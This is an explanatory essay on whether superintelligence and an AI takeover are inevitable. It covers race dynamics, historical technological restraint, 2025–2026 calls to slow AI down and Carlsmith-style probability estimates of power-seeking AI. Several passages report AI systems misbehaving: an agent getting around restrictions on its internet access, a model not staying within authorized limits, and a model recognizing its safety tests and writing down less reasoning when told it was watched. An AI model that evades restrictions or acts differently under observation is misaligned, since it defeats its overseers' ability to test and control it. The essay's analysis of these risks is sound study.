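Nothing supports the idea that a superintelligence's control over matter would be unlimited. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the universe began. That is too few to check every possible combination of 400 parts, and Colossus could not complete this kind of exhaustive search for about 100. Some of today's physics may be wrong, and a superintelligence might be the first to notice. But a correction could tighten the limits as well as loosen them, so the possibility of error is no reason to expect the limits to disappear.

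The idea that a superintelligence could do anything physics permits has some support. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, and neither Smalley nor anyone else has found a law of physics that forbids Drexler's nanofactories. However, a possible object is useful only if someone can find a way to make it with existing tools, and each new tool may require experiments that thinking cannot replace. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, an extreme case, breaks no known law, but nobody has any idea how to build it. Physics sets an upper limit that a superintelligence might approach in some fields over a long time.

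There is a much better case that a superintelligence could do far more than people can now. Most technology is nowhere near its physical limits, and output could grow without new science if machines can do all the work. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Four doublings would be enough, and ten would multiply output a thousandfold. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much, including weapons. That power would build up over years, starting with mines, power lines and factories that anyone could see.

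## The claim that the outcome is inevitable

The five steps describe what would follow if people kept building more capable AI. Many who accept them add that people are bound to keep building it, so the outcome is inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean three things here. The weakest claim is that someone will eventually build whatever people can build. A stronger claim is that nobody can stop because of competition. The strongest is that the outcome will be the same whatever people choose.

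### What people can build, someone will build

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of the first claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He argues that general progress makes neglected projects easier, until a tiny effort is enough to complete them.

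Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or people might never develop one that they could reach. The conjecture also sets no date, and he points out that people may obtain a capability without ever using it.

Someone is certain to build a given machine eventually only if the yearly chance of it doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance is 1% every year, there is a 63% chance that the machine exists after 100 years, and over 99% after 500. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year because governments get better at enforcing a ban, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 19%. Bostrom's singleton, a world order with a single highest authority, might be able to enforce such a ban.

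Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, go much further in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilization to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Their second piece of evidence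 is that societies isolated from each other developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers.

Simultaneous discovery shows that an invention rarely depends on one person. It is weak evidence about whether people can decide against one, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The second argument leaves out large differences. For example, the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

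Two societies may obtain the same capability in different ways. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of natural gas because of the electric power industry's influence on consumers decades ago. Households still got refrigeration, which fits Bostrom's conjecture, but the industry's influence on the design doesn't fit the claim that technologies develop in roughly the same way regardless of what people do.

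### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers's premises hold only if no "defeater" stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, and he does not predict what people will choose. He lists three kinds of defeater: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Machines could be disinclined too, since a system more intelligent than any person might decide not to build its successor.

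He assumes that anyone able to do something will do it if they want to enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater must therefore affect either the motivation or the circumstances. A law against training very large models could affect both, by deterring companies and cutting off their supply of chips.

Chalmers deliberately defined "defeater" narrowly. If anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, his conclusion would be the trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. His definition excludes diminishing returns to research, for example, because they would mean that machines lack the ability to create much better machines, not that something stops them from using it. A sceptic who relies on diminishing returns therefore has to reject one of the premises.

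His conclusion about what intelligent systems will do is therefore conditional on nothing interfering, and he accepts that AI research cannot rule out interference. Anyone who uses his argument to show that superintelligence is inevitable must also show that no defeater will occur.

### Whether competition leaves anyone able to stop

Some people argue that competition makes the outcome inevitable. Vinge wrote in 1993 that banning an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that every week an AI company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So none of them wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released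 a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how dangerous the companies think the race is. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two companies. In the last two columns, if either company races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 10 points.

| | Rival slows, no danger | Rival races, no danger | Rival slows, 20% danger | Rival races, 20% danger |
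|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Without the danger of catastrophe, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In this example, once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%, a company does best by doing what its rival does. Both would then be content to slow down if each could be sure the other would too.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar point without the numbers. If an AI would probably destroy its makers, they have no economic incentive to build it and would do so only by mistake. She recognises that such mistakes are likely, because developers may misjudge the danger or care too little about later harms. If several companies are competing, the least worried one can keep them all racing.

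In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, describe this as building an option and recommend preparing it now, though they are uncertain whether anyone will need it.

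The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

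Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so giving up a large share of it sets a company back less than one might expect. China is also short of chips. The argument is strongest for a modest slowdown. If American companies stopped altogether, Chinese companies would progress more slowly on their own but would eventually catch up.

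### Whether choices can change the outcome

The economist Noah Smith accepts that people could slow AI down but doubts that doing so would help much. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026, he argues that if AI has to reach some threshold to start an explosion, a slowdown would only delay the explosion. Halving the speed of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he considers that impossible. He also expects research on making AI safe to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, after which the superintelligence would decide what it wants.

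Smith's other argument does not depend on an explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and hardly anyone calls that an explosion. Smith thinks that if progress continues at this rate, AI will look like a god within our lifetimes.

Grace thinks people too easily treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, as Smith does in his first argument. Five years is longer than the time between GPT-4 and the AI systems of 2026, and researchers and governments could do a lot in that time. Smith's view that a delay would make no difference depends on his claim that a superintelligence will set its own goals. But a superintelligence has to start from its predecessors' goals, and people can influence those before the intelligence explosion begins.

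In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), the legal scholar John Danaher separates the question of whether people will build superhuman AI from what happens next. His "inevitability thesis" is that people will unavoidably create an unfriendly superhuman AI, one whose goals conflict with ours. He describes two ways of accepting the thesis and two of rejecting it.

| Position | Do people build superhuman AI? | What can people still control? |
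|---|---|---|
| Strong inevitability | Yes, an unfriendly one | Nothing, because it can achieve its goals |
| Containment | Yes, an unfriendly one | Whether it has the power to achieve its goals |
| Husbandry | Yes, a friendly one | What its goals are |
| Strong evitability | No | Whether it exists |

Only the first row leaves people with no influence on the outcome. Danaher places Kurzweil in the third row, so Kurzweil can believe both that the singularity is certain to come and that people can make it a good one. Danaher was most pessimistic about this thesis. He thought that if a technology is feasible, offers a strategic advantage and rewards the people who create it, someone will probably create it. That supports the claim about competition but not the claim that choices have no effect, because he had not ruled out a friendly AI.

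Bostrom takes a similar view of his own conjecture. Even if people eventually obtain every capability, he says, the results may depend on the order in which the technologies arrive, the laws and cultures of the time, individual decisions and chance. A world that learns to control AI before it builds a superintelligence could end up very different from one that builds the superintelligence first.

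### Technologies people delayed or abandoned

Grace finds many valuable technologies that people have slowed down for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified crops, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. These examples are evidence against the claim that nobody can resist a useful technology. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Economic forces can also be surprisingly weak even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

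The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though Maas says that many need further study. Those he describes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include:

- weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up
- a nuclear bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which the physicist Edward Teller planned but never built
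- OGAS, a Soviet computer network that would have been an early form of internet
- firearms in Japan, which the Tokugawa shoguns restricted for 250 years

Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned weapons are much less well known than successful ones. When a state gives up a technology, historians may also assume that it would never have worked, but sometimes they are right. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. Cases like this are weak evidence that people can resist a technology that works.

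Barnett and colleagues try to explain the exceptions. They say that countries could give up nuclear energy because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning people would take decades to bring any advantage. They think the real test is a technology whose unique capabilities bring a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. This narrows their claim to a few technologies, but AI could well be one of them.

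The test they propose gives a mixed result. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which were abandoned. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But nobody prevented the first bomb, and no agreement has eliminated the weapons since. If a single superintelligence could bring about step 4, limiting the number of developers to nine would not be enough to prevent it.

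AI is also easier to copy than a bomb, because a trained model is a computer file and every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition. Barnett and colleagues point out that this policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. But encryption runs on any laptop, while the most capable AI models need expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

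Falling costs would gradually weaken this obstacle. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, and Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. Together these would reduce the cost of training a model of a given ability from $1 billion to about $3 million in five years. If software efficiency improved by only 9% a year, the much lower estimate, the cost would still fall to about $175 million. A ban would slow some of this progress, since much of it comes from research the ban would stop. But governments would still have to watch more and more potential developers, so delaying AI for five years should be much easier than preventing it for fifty.

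Maas also thinks that restraint would be harder for AI than in most of his cases. States more easily gave up technologies that took many years to develop with no profitable product along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI is already profitable, and many companies and countries develop it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But public dislike of AI has grown since Maas wrote. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast.

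### Calls to slow down in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it did not lead to a ban.

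The companies' leaders changed their position a year later. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies, and eventually an international agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

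The governments that could have enforced it were much less willing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. At about the same time, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and send people who work on it to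 prison for 20 years.

In November, after the Riemann proof, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he urged the industry to question its belief that superintelligence is bound to come and that people only have to work out how to make it safe. This shows at least that not everyone in charge of building such systems believes the outcome is inevitable.

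In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that voluntary measures are not enough. He asked Congress to require outside audits, let regulators ban dangerous models, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. UA.News reports that they proposed a flexible cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving to the next level. They suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently.

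Competition law could also hinder a slowdown. If rival companies agree among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A slowdown required by law would avoid this problem.

### What the companies' pauses tell us

OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily stopped some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th while it tightened security around its new model, GPT-6 Astra. In late September it paused training and most other work involving tools for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported around the same time that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not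 reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first and was willing to extend the delay if they were not good enough by January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, according to UA.News.

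These pauses refute the crudest version of the competition argument, in which no company can stop even briefly. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, though UA.News lists other good news for the company that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down benefits the laboratories financially because each new model costs much more than the last.

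But a pause of weeks is a small sacrifice. If AI's time horizon doubles about every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Anthropic also kept its smaller research projects going, which will make up for part of the delay. None of these pauses was long enough to show whether a company would keep waiting after a rival had overtaken it, which would be a much better test.

The effect of a pause depends as much on what the company pauses as on how long the pause lasts. A company that delays a model's release can still use the model internally to develop the next one, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays as slowing AI down. Postponing a training run does slow it down, at least for that company.

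A pause also achieves little if the company resumes without solving the problem. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The August pause shows that OpenAI could stop its largest training run, but the release suggests that commercial pressure still affected what it did afterwards.

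### The comparison with religion

Critics have long said that belief in the singularity resembles a religion. People who hold it expect an event that will transform the world, a mind with godlike powers, and possibly eternal life. Blaze Media's *GOD-TIER AI?*, an opinion piece from 2026, likens a sudden takeoff to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker develops the comparison, arguing that Silicon Valley's visions of the future offer salvation through technology, including an escape from death, and justify the wealth and power of the people who promote them.

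MIT Technology Review also argues that people who announce an inevitable future, like ancient seers, can claim special knowledge and earn lecture fees from it. Their audience, it argues, gets the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided and that they can still find a good place in it. *The future of AI is already written* invites this suspicion, since it ends by recruiting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

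The standard reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. People can believe something true because it comforts them or makes them rich. The psychological explanation also has to cover both Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill everyone, although some religions have both a heaven and a hell. Bostrom acknowledges that the future of humanity was traditionally a subject for theology. He concludes that people should separate stories told for their symbolic value from literal predictions, and judge the predictions by their plausibility.

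This reply succeeds against Becker and *MIT Technology Review* on whether the belief is true. Their arguments still give people a reason to discount the confidence of anyone who profits from a prediction and to look at the evidence instead.

The claim that the outcome is inevitable does not answer the objection raised by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, because their objection is about evidence. Their paper *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012) compares belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. It finds that neither rational argument nor observation adequately supports belief in the singularity, and concludes that believers are fideists, people who rely on faith without such support. The paper does not claim that the singularity won't happen.

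That criticism was reasonable in 2012, when there was hardly any evidence about self-improving AI. It is now less convincing for the early steps, because researchers can measure what AI systems do and how much they speed up research. The critics still have a strong case against anyone who is certain of steps 4 and 5, and an even stronger one against anyone certain that nobody can prevent them.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about, much as chip companies kept Moore's law going by treating it as a target. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among the people who create AI. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If many of them feel this way, a law that slowed every company at once might meet less resistance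 inside the industry than the argument from competition suggests.

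## How doubt about each step adds up

A person can find each of the five steps plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the conclusion requires all five to hold.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that a whole chain holds is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 if step 1 is true, times the probability of step 3 if steps 1 and 2 are true, and so on. The table shows the results for invented numbers, with every step given the same probability.

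| Each step, if the earlier ones are true | All five steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real steps. Most people would call 80% fairly confident, but someone who is that sure of each step should think the conclusion twice as likely to be false as true.

The condition "if the earlier ones are true" makes a large difference. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely today, but the discoveries that would make one true would also make the other 90% likely. The chance of both is then 45%, not 25%. Evidence for one step can also make another less likely. If many companies reach human-level AI at once, that would support step 2 but make it less likely that a single actor gains decisive power.

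A chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. If someone gives step 5 a probability of 10%, new evidence that raises step 2 from 80% to 100% makes the conclusion only a quarter more likely, and the conclusion's probability still can't exceed 10%.

This is a problem for anyone who says the outcome is inevitable. If "inevitable" means at least 95% likely, the five steps have to be about 99% likely on average, or about 99.8% if it means 99% likely. The claim that nobody will stop the process adds a sixth step, which needs about the same confidence. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so even if they were certain of everything else, they could consider the whole argument at most 80% likely to come true by then.

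### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the related argument that AI systems will seek power and permanently take it from people by 2070. He relies less than Bostrom on recursive self-improvement or a single dominant actor. The systems he considers outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

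In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely the same premises were. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with Carlsmith's own. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
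| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 40% |
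| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith describes his numbers as unstable. Low guesses for the premises gave him about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also considers the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

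Splitting up the argument shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought it more likely than he did that people will build systems that are hard to control. But they gave the last three premises a combined 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Part of that gap concerns values, because whether losing power would ruin the future is, as Carlsmith says, largely a philosophical question. He lowered his estimate only a little, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and forecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future.

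The superforecasters put the probability of all six premises together at 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Their answers may still be consistent, because the table gives the median for each question, and the product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median for all six premises together. But we would also expect this gap if people set the probabilities of single steps too low.

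Nate Soares thinks the risk is far higher. Carlsmith had also written a version of the argument with only three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again about 5% in total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total, and he suspects that even this is too low. The totals differ because the two men gave the premises different probabilities, and multiplying those probabilities doesn't show whose are right.

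### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplied to about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

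Yudkowsky thinks people who reason in stages don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. If Trump had won four stages, Silver must have misjudged his popularity, and the remaining stages would be much easier to win. People also overlook other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the essay, points out that Trump had enough delegates after the fifth stage, so the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. People also avoid extreme probabilities. If someone splits a step into ten parts and gives each part 90%, the whole step gets only 35%, and a sceptic can always lower that figure by adding more parts.

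Many readers objected to calling this a fallacy. The multiplication is correct, and one reader quoted a former participant in a forecasting tournament who said its top forecasters used the method all the time. Others complained that people can use the label to dismiss an estimate without saying which number is wrong. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) connects Yudkowsky's point with the opposite mistake, where people supposedly fail to multiply at all when faced with a chain of independent events.

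Pessimists can misuse the method just as easily. Max Harms, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Those seemingly optimistic odds imply a 63% chance of extinction within the century. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, listing alternatives has a similar weakness. If something can happen in five independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance that it happens is 67%. If each way should have been given 5%, the correct total is 23%.

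With only five steps, overly cautious estimates for each have a limited effect on the combined probability, and critics have separate reasons for disputing each step. Yudkowsky's point about imagining the earlier steps is more serious here. Hardly anyone can picture a world that already contains a superintelligence well enough to judge what would happen next, so estimates for steps 4 and 5 could be much too low or much too high.

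### Steps that can be bypassed

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives the probability of only one route. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computing power has a 70% chance of continuing to grow as step 1 requires, and that this growth would have an 80% chance of producing human-level AI. The chance of reaching human-level AI by this route is 56%. If the growth stopped, better algorithms might still have a 50% chance of producing it, which adds 15 percentage points and brings the total to 71%.

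This alternative is realistic, since better training methods such as Chinchilla's have already substituted for extra hardware, and larger budgets can make up for slower chips for a while. Doubts about Moore's law therefore weaken the argument less than simply multiplying the probabilities of each step would suggest.

Later steps have substitutes too, but most of them lead somewhere else.

| Step | What could take its place | Where that leads |
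|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially | Better algorithms or larger budgets | Human-level AI, as in the original argument |
| 2. Human-level AI | AI that is excellent at AI research but not at everything | Self-improvement, at first in software |
| 3. Superintelligence | Millions of fast human-level systems | Great power without superintelligence |
| 4. One actor gains decisive power | Many organizations hand decisions to AI | People lose power, but no single winner emerges |

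The millions of copies that Amodei expects could transform science and industry even if none were far more intelligent than the best people. Carlsmith allows for this by counting the power that all the systems gain together. Luuk goes further, arguing that large effects don't require exceptional intelligence. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited an autocratic state, with its army, budgets and officials.

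Luuk also breaks a fast catastrophe down into conditions, some of which can be met in more than one way. A superintelligence must either know enough already or learn quickly, and it must then turn its knowledge into control quickly and misuse that control. If it had a 30% chance of already knowing enough and, failing that, a 40% chance of learning quickly, its chance of meeting the knowledge condition would be 58%. Kelly's objection that experiments take months applies only to learning about the physical world. An AI that attacked computer networks could test its ideas in seconds, and one that obtained an existing weapon might not need to discover anything.

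These routes make it more likely that AI will bring great power or great harm, but not that anyone will gain practically unlimited control over matter. Since that control is the conclusion of the original argument, nothing can replace step 5.

### Words that change their meaning

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each step starts from exactly what the previous one established. If a word changes meaning between two steps, the argument contains an extra step that nobody has given a probability.

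People often stretch the word "exponential" in this way. They apply it first to computing power, then to AI, and then to intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accused Chalmers of this after hearing him lecture. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asks why extrapolating computing power should support a conclusion about anything else. Chalmers denied that he had extrapolated. His published argument relies on brain emulation and evolution instead, so the criticism fits Moravec and Kurzweil better.

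Computing power and AI's abilities can grow at very different rates. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2 times a year, which by Kaplan's formula reduces a model's loss by about 7% a year. If both trends continued for ten years, compute would grow 1.7 million times while the loss fell by about half. METR's time horizon, however, has grown exponentially. So AI's abilities can grow exponentially by some measures, but people could learn this only by testing AI systems, not from the growth of computing power. The time horizon, in turn, doesn't show how fast AI's power over the world is growing.

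"Intelligence" can change its meaning between steps 3 and 4. AI systems count as more intelligent than most people because they beat them on many tests. People control the fate of gorillas because they are more intelligent, but also because they cooperate and accumulate knowledge, which test scores measure only in part. Higher test scores therefore don't show that AI will control the fate of people.

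Carlsmith avoids this problem by using "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He says he does not mean better at achieving objectives in general, and he makes the loss of human power a separate premise.

Luuk illustrates the gap with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no long record of planetary observations and none of the experiments that later made physicists doubt Newton. The example shows that missing knowledge can hold back a great mind, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a superintelligence would lack, since it would start with everything people know today.

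Such a gap can greatly change the result. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that AI will surpass people on every intelligence test, and a 95% chance that anything better than people at getting its way in the world will dominate them. Together these make domination 90% likely only if an AI with the best test scores is certain to be better than people at getting its way. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the probability of domination by this route falls to 45%.

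### Acting on a small probability

Someone can think that a catastrophe probably won't happen and still want governments to act. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog took this position in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Harms quotes at length. He multiplied five probabilities:

- People build superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training leaves them dangerous: 30%.
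- Better safety methods fail too: 30%.
- People don't shut the systems down after near misses: 40%.
- The systems are then able to defeat humanity: 80%.

The product is 2.6%. He calls himself an optimist compared with others who have studied the question, but he finds a risk of this size insane and thinks the world should do much more to reduce it. People insure their houses against far less likely fires, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2.6% chance would mean an expected loss of more than 200 million lives.

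Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and what it costs. If it lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, it is worthwhile when the loss would be more than 100 times the cost. A long ban on AI research could delay new medicines, for instance, so its supporters need to show that it would make people safer, though not that a catastrophe is likely.

A low estimate may also depend on people taking precautions. If nobody shut the systems down after near misses, Bentham's Bulldog's figure would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%. He also counts a worldwide ban among the reasons people might never build superintelligence. Harms objects to treating the possibility that people will stop as a reason to lower the estimate, and thinks this shows what is wrong with reducing the whole question to a single number.

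However, high stakes do not make a forecast more likely to be true. Someone who supports strict safeguards because of a 5% risk should still expect the catastrophe not to happen. If human extinction is at stake, even a guessed probability of one in a billion can seem to justify almost any expense, so people who ask for costly precautions need some evidence for their estimate.
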